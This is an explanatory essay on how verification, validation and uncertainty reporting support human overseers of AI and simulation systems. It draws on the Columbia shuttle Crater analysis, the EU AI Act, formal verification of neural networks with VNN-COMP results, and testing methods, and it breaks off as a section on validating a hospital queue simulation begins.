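# Verification, validation and uncertainty reporting for human oversight of AI decision systems

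## What an overseer needs to know before accepting a machine's decision

In human oversight, a person monitors an automated system's outputs and has the authority to accept, correct, override or stop them. This person, the overseer, might be a radiologist reading a scan that software has already flagged, or a flight manager looking at the result of an engineering simulation. In both cases a decision system, meaning software that makes or recommends decisions, has produced an answer, and the overseer has to judge whether to act on it.

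Engineers had ways to supply the knowledge this judgement needs long before modern AI. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks how well it matches the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty reporting adds a statement of how far off an output may be. In one well-documented case, involving a fairly simple equation and a space shuttle, the results of these practices failed to reach the people in charge.

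### The Columbia assessment, January 2003

The day after the shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, NASA's photo analysts saw on film that a large piece of debris, later identified as insulating foam, had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. No camera had caught the impact clearly, so nobody could tell whether it had damaged the wing. The board that later investigated the accident reconstructed the following two weeks almost hour by hour in its report, which Spaceflight Now reproduced.

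Over the weekend, analysts at the contractor Boeing used the images to make two estimates of the debris's size, 20 × 20 × 2 inches and 20 × 16 × 6 inches. They estimated that it was travelling at about 750 feet per second and struck at less than 20 degrees. The board found these estimates remarkably accurate. To estimate the damage, the analysts used Crater, a Boeing model that predicts how deep a piece of debris will go into the shuttle's heat-protection tiles. Boeing had tuned it to impact tests with small pieces of foam, ice and metal, and engineers normally used it to predict whether small debris, usually ice from the tank, would threaten the orbiter during launch. Crater was suited to debris of about three cubic inches. The larger estimate was 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times that size, and the board's own best figure was 400 times.

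Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile, which would leave the aluminium airframe exposed to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. Crater had overpredicted the depth of damage in tests with small projectiles, so they regarded it as a "conservative" tool. Its equation also left out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile outer part. The team therefore assumed that the debris hadn't gone through the tile.

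The argument about the dense layer is at least about tiles. The argument about conservatism is flawed because the engineers applied a true finding about the model to a case where nobody had checked it. Crater's errors were conservative for small debris, but Boeing's tests gave no reason to expect them to stay conservative at several hundred times the volume.

Something similar happened with the panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, that formed the leading edge of the wing. The analysts had a Crater-like algorithm for these panels, calibrated in 1984 on ice impacts. It indicated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate the panels. A separate analysis of the debris's possible paths included one that hit the panels at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged, by a qualitative extrapolation from the test data, that foam hitting at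 up to 21 degrees would not penetrate. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody ran another analysis.

At 7:00 a.m. on 24 January the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed the room that supplied engineering expertise to the mission. It stressed that the point of impact was very uncertain and that the debris was hundreds of times larger than the standard in Crater's database, but concluded that its limited analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue. An hour later McCormack summarised the findings aloud, without the charts, to the Mission Management Team. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle, but the transcript does not mention the range of debris for which Crater was suitable. The chair, Linda Ham, asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, and then whether the only issue was repairs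 after landing. McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the debris strike.

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had entered through a breach in the leading edge.

This doesn't vindicate Crater, because the tile calculation concerned a different part of the wing from the one that failed, and a model so far outside its tested range can raise a justified alarm by luck. The narrower lesson for oversight is that the managers accepted a conclusion without knowing that the model was outside that range, so they couldn't judge how little to rely on it.

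### Verification, validation and the limits of both

Verifying Crater would have meant checking that the program computed its penetration equation correctly. A program can pass that check and still omit the effect of a tile's dense lower layer, because the equation does not include it. Validation means firing projectiles at real tiles and measuring the holes to see how well the equation predicts them.

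Validation is always relative to an intended use, meaning the decisions, users, cases and conditions that the system is meant for and has been assessed for. The domain of validation is the range of inputs over which somebody has compared the outputs with reality and found them good enough. People can go outside the intended use or the domain separately, by asking a new question about familiar inputs or by applying a familiar question to unusual inputs. With Columbia, NASA and its contractors did both. The debris was far too large for Crater's domain of validation, and nobody had used Crater before while a mission was in orbit. The change of use mattered in its own right, because a tool that exaggerates damage is serviceable for screening out threats, but its known tendency to exaggerate gives people a reason to dismiss an alarm when they need to decide whether a particular wing has a hole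 in it.

Finally, uncertainty is how far the truth may lie from the output. Part of it comes from variation in the world and part from ignorance that better information could reduce. Much of the uncertainty about the space shuttle Columbia came from not knowing where the foam had struck, which a good photograph might have shown. After the accident, NASA wrote a standard for models and simulations that covers what to tell the people who rely on their results.

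### What overseers do, and what makes them effective

Oversight includes several jobs that require different knowledge. One is approving single decisions, as when a radiologist accepts or corrects a report on one patient. The radiologist needs to know how uncertain the system's output is for this scan, and whether the system has been validated on scans like it. Another job is watching a running system for malfunctions, for which the overseer most needs to know how the system normally behaves. A third is deciding whether to use the system at all, either for a whole class of cases or for today's. That decision depends on how often the system errs in its intended use and how serious the consequences are.

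Researchers differ on how much human oversight includes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system's operation or effects. It treats monitoring of system performance and engineering decisions as additional duties that the same person might hold. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts much of that work as oversight. Its framework has at least three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system behaves over many cases, and compliance oversight of whether it meets regulations and contracts. The paper's example is software that estimates the probability of bleeding in each head scan. Radiologists or emergency clinicians use the tool, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and clinical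 safety officers watch for drift in the software's performance.

The wider definition is more useful here because the layers depend on each other for information. A radiologist looking at one scan cannot tell that the error rate has doubled since the hospital bought a new scanner. Someone who reviews results across many scans can, and then has to tell the radiologist.

Both groups take the aim of oversight to be lower risk, and from this aim Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks this if the stop button doesn't work or if the organisation routinely ignores overseers' objections. The second is epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation, even if imperfect, to recognise a risk and know an action that would reduce it.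 The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. A job so dull that any normal person's attention would wander undermines it. The fourth is fitting intentions, which essentially means wanting to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues add that the first three together suffice for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. Employers therefore have poor grounds for blaming an overseer who lacked the knowledge to judge an output that turned out wrong.

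The conditions also interact, as Columbia shows. Three days before the briefing, Ham said of the foam strike, "I don't think there is much we can do". When engineers tried to get military images of the wing, Ham gave much the same reason for not pursuing them, according to someone's notes. A belief about causal power had removed the motive to find out what the damage was, even though what could have been done depended partly on the damage.

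Gaube and colleagues grade the effectiveness of human oversight by how demanding it is. At the least demanding level, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the overseer must notice an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding level is synergy, where the person and system together outperform either alone. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

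The best-known obstacle to appropriate reliance is automation bias. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias makes erroneous outputs harder to catch because the overseer has stopped looking for evidence that could contradict them. People also override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. The Columbia engineers did not suffer from automation bias when they read the tile result, since they explained away the machine's alarm. A warning against trusting machines too much would not have helped them. They needed to know how reliable this machine's alarms were for debris of this size.

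### Are verification, validation and stated uncertainty really prerequisites?

The case for treating this knowledge as a precondition of oversight runs as follows.

1. Oversight reduces harm only if the overseer rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones.
2. To do that, the overseer needs evidence of correctness, either from checking the output itself or from knowing how the system performs on cases like this one.
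3. In many uses the overseer can't check the output itself, at reasonable cost, before having to act.
4. Knowledge of how the system performs on such cases comes from verification, validation and stated uncertainty.

So in those uses, oversight that reduces harm requires all of this work to have happened first.

A little arithmetic supports the opening premise. Suppose a share *p* of outputs is wrong, accepting a wrong output costs *L*, and rejecting a right one costs *c*. (Rejecting a wrong output costs nothing.) An overseer with no evidence at all rejects at some rate *r*, the same for right and wrong outputs. The expected cost per output is then

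(1 − *r*) · *pL* + *r* · (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is a weighted average of the cost of accepting everything, *pL*, and the cost of rejecting everything, (1 − *p*)*c*, so it can never be lower than the smaller of the two. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, with *L* = 10 and *c* = 1. Accepting everything costs 1,000, rejecting everything costs 900, and an overseer who tosses a coin costs 950 on average, not counting wages. An overseer who can partly distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, rejecting 70 of the 100 wrong outputs but also 90 of the 900 right ones, reduces the cost to 390.

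With the same numbers, even the crudest decision, whether to use this system without any review, needs validation. It depends on whether the system's error rate is above or below one in eleven, and someone must have measured that rate. The premise assumes that the goal is to reduce harm. Oversight may also serve accountability, and an uninformed signature might contribute to that, though in a way the people affected would hardly value.

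The second premise holds even when the overseer is an expert who can judge the case independently. A radiologist can check the software's output by reading the scan, but that check is fallible too. When the two disagree, the sensible choice depends on how often each is right about scans of this kind, so the radiologist needs to know their own track record as well as the software's.

The third premise limits the argument most. Some outputs contain the evidence needed to check them. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small and well-understood program can check every step, and the proof is correct whether or not the system is usually reliable. Much the same is true of a delivery schedule that must satisfy a list of constraints, or a solution to an equation that anyone can substitute back in. The overseer still has to trust the checker and make sure that the formal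 statement matches what people meant, which is verification and validation of a much smaller object. No such check exists for a forecast, a diagnosis or a credit score. People find out later whether it was right, if they find out at all, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

Many cases lie somewhere between, and policy partly determines how hard they are to check. Engineers and managers made three separate requests for images of Columbia's wing, which could have offered a direct check on the calculations. On 22 January NASA asked the military to prepare to take images, then cancelled the request within 90 minutes. The board found no evidence that anyone had tried to establish how good the images would be or what they would cost. The engineers learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need". They wanted the images because their analysis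 was too uncertain, yet they had to use that analysis to prove the need. Good images would have been worth more than any refinement of Crater, so an organisation in that position should first ask whether it can look directly.

One objection to the fourth premise is that people learn when to trust a tool by using it, which is true where there are many cases and the results come back quickly. A weather forecaster, for example, learns every morning whether the last forecast was right. Where failures are rare, though, experience consists mostly of risks that happened not to cause harm. At the meeting on 24 January Ham asked, "We've seen pieces of this size before haven't we?", and earlier shuttles had indeed lost large pieces of foam and returned safely. On one of the flights the managers had in mind, the foam had hit a booster rocket rather than the wing, but they did not examine that difference.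 Informal experience is a kind of validation with no record of the domain it covers. Some oversight needs little knowledge of this sort. An overseer can stop a factory robot that is swinging at people without knowing its error rate, but such obvious failures are the easier part of the job.

The argument therefore holds well for outputs that an overseer cannot easily check, but is much weaker where an easy and reliable check exists. Even where it holds, it establishes only a necessary condition. Any of the three other conditions of Sterz and colleagues can fail even when the overseer is fully informed. Giving people information also doesn't guarantee that they use it. Sterz and colleagues' review of the research describes the benefits of confidence scores and of training for overseers as inconsistent, and experiments that test the person and the system together support this. McCormack, for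 example, had heard about Crater's limits an hour before the management meeting. The managers themselves heard that there was a lot of uncertainty, but not how much or what to do about it, and they went on to the next item.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, writes parts of this argument into law and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. The Act distinguishes the provider, who places a system on the market, from the deployer, who uses it.

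Under *Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's website, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use that state its intended purpose, the level of accuracy against which the provider has tested and validated it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for specific groups of people and specifications for the input data. This comes close to a legal duty to disclose the intended use and the domain of validation. Under such a rule, Crater's instructions would have had to disclose that its validation extended only to three cubic inches.

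*Article 14*, as presented on the European Commission's page, requires providers to supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it or to override it, and stop it in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names, but it does not mention the opposite error of dismissing a sound output. For systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features, at least two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, though some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

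Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective human oversight, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does most to support causal power and epistemic access. Its clause on automation bias touches on self-control, but the article doesn't mention the overseer's intentions.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but sets no figures. It also obliges the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions. More important for the overseer, none of these three articles expressly requires a system to state how uncertain it is about the case at hand. A provider could truthfully declare 94% accuracy and leave the overseer to guess which outputs are wrong. One might read a duty to report uncertainty into the requirement that overseers be able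 to interpret the output correctly.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the late establishment of national authorities. It also confirms a grace period, under which a provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays unchanged. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may also limit specific requirements, including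 those in these three articles, where product law already gives equal or better protection.

The standards are supposed to turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then the extended one in August. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, which Ingenieros.es, in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), identifies as EN 18286:2026, on quality management in organisations that provide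 AI systems. The others were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for measuring accuracy or designing for oversight. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called on the Commission to make the process of writing the standards more open.

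## Writing the specification and verifying the system against it

Verification can't start without a written specification. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) treats writing the specification as a separate first step, and a difficult one for systems that act with little supervision.

### What to write down before any test

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, mentions face recognition for access control as a system that engineers could bias towards refusing entry. A specification for such a system might begin like this, with invented figures.

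| Item | Entry for the gate |
|---|---|
| Decision | Open the gate, or keep it shut and call the guard |
| Users | Trained guards, one per shift, who also inspect vehicles |
| Permitted inputs | One face in view of the fixed camera, with the lamps on |
| Costs of error | Refusing an employee: a few minutes' delay. Admitting an intruder: possible theft of nuclear material |
| Acceptance limits | Refuses at most 1 employee in 50 and admits at most 1 impostor in 10,000 |
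| What the overseer can change | Can open or lock the gate by hand, but cannot alter the match threshold |

The limits depend on the consequences of each error, so the site tolerates far more refused employees than admitted intruders. The team should set both limits before testing, because anyone who sets them afterwards can choose limits that the gate already meets. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew partly out of the Columbia investigation, leaves acceptance criteria to each programme but requires NASA's delegated technical authority to approve them.

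The specification should include the guards' powers because they change what needs checking. If guards could lower the match threshold to clear a queue, the team would have to check the gate at every threshold the guards could choose. Guards must also be able to bring the gate to a safe state in time. The gate is safe when shut, unless there is a fire inside, and the specification should include exceptions like this too.

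Some of these entries call for verification and others for validation. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, assign user requirements to validation and functional requirements to verification. Counting how many impostors get through the gate is validation, while checking that the gate never opens when the match score is below the threshold is verification, which an engineer can do without testing the gate on impostors.

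### Why a learned system has only part of a specification

The threshold rule is easy to specify, but the face matching isn't. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that people define ordinary software deductively, either by stating the output for each input or by setting out the rules the program must follow. With machine learning, developers choose a data set and a training objective, and the system's behaviour follows from patterns in the data. Kroll and Berzins ask what anyone is supposed to verify such a system against without an explicit specification.

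Developers can rarely fill this gap. Adelard notes that if someone could state the right output for every input, programmers could probably write it as ordinary code and wouldn't need AI. The written requirement therefore stays general ("match faces to the staff list"), and training examples supply the detail. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats these examples as the specification of a learned component. That specification will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of, say, camera image and laser scan.

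As a result, much of the model's behaviour goes unverified. Engineers assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. But Adelard warns that an AI model's output often doesn't vary smoothly with its input, so good results on either side of an untested input don't guarantee a good result for that input. A network can also fit its examples by learning the wrong rule. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. The examples may also contradict the written requirement. If people have mislabelled some of the images, a network that fits them perfectly will violate the requirement.

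Neural networks are also more awkward to repair than ordinary code, where an engineer can usually show what else a correction affects. Retraining a network to remove one error changes its behaviour on other inputs too, and nobody can yet predict those changes for any but the simplest models. Test evidence therefore applies only to the version tested, and the team has to test each new version.

Developers can still specify more than a general requirement. The National Academies suggest cataloguing scenarios, such as a car turning right across a pedestrian crossing, with the amount and variety of training data each one needs. They also suggest that a separate team draw up its own data requirements for verification and validation. Similar requirements from several teams working independently are a good sign. Engineers can state some properties without examples, and exactly enough to try to prove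 them. For example, the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part should not rise as the signs of wear increase.

### Checking a simulation's code and its solutions

A simulation starts with a fuller specification, because somebody has written down the equations it is meant to solve. A computer usually solves them approximately, by dividing space or time into small steps. Engineers therefore check that the program solves its equations correctly, which is called code verification, and estimate the numerical error in a particular result, which is called solution verification.

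To verify code, an engineer runs the program on a problem with a known exact answer, and can manufacture such a problem if necessary. Suppose the program solves d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + *s*(*t*), where the engineer may choose *s*. If they pick *y* = sin *t* as the answer, its rate of change is cos *t*, so the equation holds when *s*(*t*) = cos *t* + sin *t*. The engineer runs the program with that *s* and checks that, as the time steps shrink, the output approaches sin *t* at the rate theory predicts for the numerical method. A program with a sign error will usually fail this check.

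Solution verification deals with the real problem, whose exact answer nobody knows. The usual method is grid refinement, which means repeating the calculation with smaller steps. Suppose a simulation puts the peak load on a part at 10.8 tonnes, and then at 10.2 and 10.05 as the engineer halves the step size *h* twice. If the error shrinks as some power *p* of the step size, the result is

*f*(*h*) = *f*₀ + *C* · *h*ᵖ,

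where *f*₀ is the value that the results approach as the steps shrink and *C* is a constant. The successive differences are 0.6 and 0.15. Each halving divides the difference by 2ᵖ, so 2ᵖ = 0.6 / 0.15 = 4, and *p* = 2. Engineers call this second-order convergence: half the step size gives a quarter of the error. The error left in the last run is 0.15 / (2² − 1) = 0.05, and the extrapolated result is 10.05 − 0.05 = 10.0.

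If the safe limit is 10.5 tonnes, the part fails in the coarsest run and passes in the finest. An overseer who receives only the result of 10.8 tonnes can't know that the outcome depended on the step size.

The extrapolation depends on the formula being right. Three runs are just enough to determine its three unknowns, so they can't also test it. The evidence for the formula is that *p* agrees with the theory of the method, if the method is second-order. A fourth run would be a proper test, and should give 10.0125 if the formula is right. Convergence also doesn't show that the code is correct. A program with a wrong coefficient can converge just as well to the solution of the wrong equation, so code verification comes first.

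### Proving a property for every input in a region

Because a trained network is a mathematical formula, it can also be checked by formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, including those never tested. A commonly checked property is local robustness, which means that the network gives an image the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

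For example, a tiny network takes two inputs, *x*₁ ranging from 0.4 to 0.6 and *x*₂ ranging from 0.1 to 0.3. It has two hidden units, *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is *y* = *h*₂ − *h*₁, and the requirement is that *y* stays above 0.1.

The simplest method carries ranges through the network.

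- *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so *h*₁ is in [0.1, 0.5].
- *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, so *h*₂ is in [0.5, 0.9].
- *y* therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

A lower bound of 0 does not prove that *y* stays above 0.1, but the requirement is true. Both hidden units stay positive, so ReLU changes nothing and *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The interval method cannot prove this because it combines the smallest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ = 0.4, with the largest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ = 0.6. No single input produces both.

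*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on verifying deployed networks, calls a verifier sound if every property it confirms is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. The interval method is sound but incomplete, so its failure to prove the requirement is not evidence that the network violates it.

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. In this example it recovers *y* = 2*x*₂ and proves the requirement. It has to approximate only where the number going into a ReLU can be positive or negative. To see this, widen the range of *x*₁ to [0.2, 0.6] and raise the requirement to *y* above 0.15. Now *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.5, and the graph of ReLU(*z*) has a kink at zero. The method bounds the graph from above with a straight line through its two ends, (5/6)(*z* + 0.1). Subtracting that line from *x*₁ +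 *x*₂ gives

*y* ≥ (*x*₁ + 11*x*₂ − 0.5) / 6,

which is smallest at *x*₁ = 0.2 and *x*₂ = 0.1, where it is about 0.133. That is much better than the interval method's −0.2 but still short of 0.15.

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem at the kink. Where *z* is zero or more, *y* = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.2. Where *z* is negative, *h*₁ is zero and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.3. Both lower bounds exceed 0.15, so the requirement holds everywhere in the region. A real network may have thousands of units with such a kink, and *n* of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The verifier therefore splits on a few units at a time and drops every branch where the bound already proves the requirement. It continues until no branches remain, it finds a counterexample or it runs out of time.

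### What current tools can verify

An annual competition tests what these methods can verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on entries from eleven teams, up from eight in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Its results were uneven across the question sets.

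| Question set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
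| Images in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu questions, some took days to answer and some runs never finished. Three tools now answer all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about the largest network, but there were only 18, and some allowed only a single pixel to change. For the much smaller vision transformers, 77 questions remained open because their internal operations are harder to bound than ReLU. The percentages don't estimate how often a user's own question would be provable, because the designers of several image sets removed questions that a simple method could already prove. This makes the rates look worse than they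 would on ordinary images.

The regions are often very small. One set, MetaRoom, involves classifying indoor objects when a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Networks that can be verified over larger regions tend to be less accurate. In another set, the designer had trained image classifiers to make proofs easier. When each pixel could change by 2/255 of its full range, one network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that the label stayed correct under every permitted change for 66.0% of test images. At 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. All the networks in the competition were much smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, which have billions of parameters.

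Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. That record doesn't prove that its code is sound. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce a proof with each property they confirm, so that a separate program can check the result.

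An overseer also needs to know what a tool's developers mean by "verified". SobolBox confirms a property when sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer describes those confirmations as "high-confidence but unsound". Another tool, ACT, confirmed all 200 vision-transformer properties, while no other tool confirmed more than 123. ACT's result could be an advance, but a tool that confirmed everything would have matched it, because the designers of that set had removed most of the false properties they could find. They warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

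Computer arithmetic adds a further difficulty, because a proof about exact numbers may fail for the deployed network, which uses rounded ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in standard double precision when the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down, but as 1 when the terms are added in a different order. For the competition, Ladner and colleagues chose one software version to check counterexamples, but they acknowledge that borderline results can still change with the details of the computation.

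### Testing where proof is out of reach

The National Academies conclude that formal methods cover only narrow classes of properties and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. An ordinary test compares an output with the right answer. The right answer is often unknown or impractical to find, so testers need another way to recognise a failure.

In property-based testing, a program generates many inputs and checks that each output has a stated property. For example, a tester can check that a route planner never sends a lorry over a bridge that is too weak for it, without knowing the best route. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs. A bank may not know the right credit score for an applicant, but it can require that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. In a simulation of a structure that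 responds linearly, doubling every load should double every deflection. The National Academies recommend altering the backgrounds of images to find shortcuts, which is a form of metamorphic testing. If a tester replaces the snow behind a bear with grass, the label should still be "bear".

A metamorphic test can't show that an answer is right, since a system that gives every applicant the same credit score passes the income test. The tester may also pick a false relation, such as assuming that mirroring an image never changes the correct answer. That holds for a photo of a bear but not for a chest X-ray, because mirroring puts the heart on the wrong side.

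Random inputs seldom hit a rare failure, so testers also search for failures deliberately. A standard method is projected gradient descent. The program calculates which small change to the input moves the output fastest towards a failure, makes that change, pulls the input back if it has left the permitted region, and repeats. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition, looks for counterexamples only in this way. On the sentence-classification set it found all 662 that α,β-CROWN found. On a set whose designers had planted counterexamples that such searches tend to miss, it found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. An unsuccessful search is therefore fair evidence that there are no easy failures and weak evidence that there are no failures at all. (How many random tests a claim about error rates needs is a statistical question that belongs to validation.)

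Chance and colleagues favour combining proofs, tests and other methods and checking whether their results agree. They also report an argument that proof before release is intractable for complex systems, so some verification has to happen while the system runs.

The simplest run-time checks are those on the input. Adel and colleagues recommend checking its format, type and range, for instance whether the brightness values in a brain scan are plausible. In their view, an unnoticed inconsistency can do more damage than one that causes an error, because the program still produces a result. A range check on debris volume would have flagged the foam in the Crater calculation.

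A range check won't catch a normal-looking picture of something new. The National Academies therefore want each learned component to have a novelty detector. They also describe a separate detector for when the whole system has left the conditions it was designed for, such as when a car meant only for clear weather meets fog. These detectors make mistakes too, especially if engineers build them with machine learning. A network learns only the features its training task requires, so it may represent an unfamiliar object the same way as a familiar one if the two differ only in other features. Engineers can test a detector on novel examples held out of training, but they can't check before release that these resemble the ones it will meet in use.

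Checks on outputs limit the damage from a wrong answer. Adelard describes systems with "limited control", which can change one plant setting, for example, up to a fixed limit without an operator's approval. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce the limit whatever the network outputs, and engineers can verify those lines thoroughly. This works well for a valve but poorly for a system that plans long sequences of actions, because nobody can list the safe sequences in advance. Adelard expects that a monitor could then react only once the system had reached an unsafe state. Kroll and Berzins caution that even where engineers can set bounds, the claim that everything within them is safe rests on assumptions that are hard to validate.

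### What a verified property tells an overseer

A proof covers every input in a specified region, so within that region it is stronger than any number of tests. To use it, the overseer needs to know in plain words what property was proved, which inputs and version of the system the proof covers, and whether it applies to the current case. Suppose engineers have proved that, for a certain range of positions and speeds, a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn towards another aircraft. Within that range, an overseer who trusts the proof can stop watching for that error and pay more attention to the sensors, because the proof doesn't show that their readings are accurate.

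A proof of robustness doesn't show that an answer is correct. If a network labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, it may give the same label to every slightly altered version of the image, and a verifier can then prove that the wrong label is stable.

The region may also differ from what people have in mind. The safeNLP set is intended to check that a classifier gives the same answer when somebody rephrases a sentence, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence and a number of reworded versions into points in a 30-dimensional space, and the property is that the classifier gives the same label to every point in the smallest box containing them. A proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model that produces the points. Some of the 662 counterexamples may also be points that correspond to no sentence.

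Finally, the specification itself may be wrong. Adelard warns that an AI system can meet its requirements and still behave in undesirable ways, because general requirements leave unusual cases unspecified. For example, engineers might prove that the nuclear site's gate opens only when the match score exceeds the threshold, and that small changes in lighting barely affect the score. The gate could still open when someone holds a printed photograph of an employee up to the camera. The system would have met its specification, which required one face in view but did not require a living person. More proofs against the same specification would not reveal the mistake, but having someone try to get in with a photograph would. Until then, a guard who had heard that the gate was "verified" might watch it less closely.

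## Validating a simulation that informs decisions

A simulation can solve its equations correctly and still describe the world badly. This matters especially to NASA, because many of its spacecraft are one of a kind and it can seldom test them in flight. The 2024 edition of NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B, sets out what analysts must do and report, and the revised handbook that accompanies it (NASA, 2026) suggests how. The standard binds a project only where a directive or contract requires it, and it leaves technical methods to each discipline.

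An invented example shows the steps with small numbers. A hospital's X-ray department can examine ten patients an hour on average, and usually between five and seven an hour arrive. The manager wants a simulation for planning staff. Suppose the real department behaves like the simplest queue in the textbooks, so that the average time a patient spends there, in minutes, is

*T* = 60 / (10 − *a*),

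where *a* is the number of arrivals per hour. The modellers don't know this formula. They assume that each extra arrival per hour adds the same number of minutes.

### Checking the concept and choosing a referent

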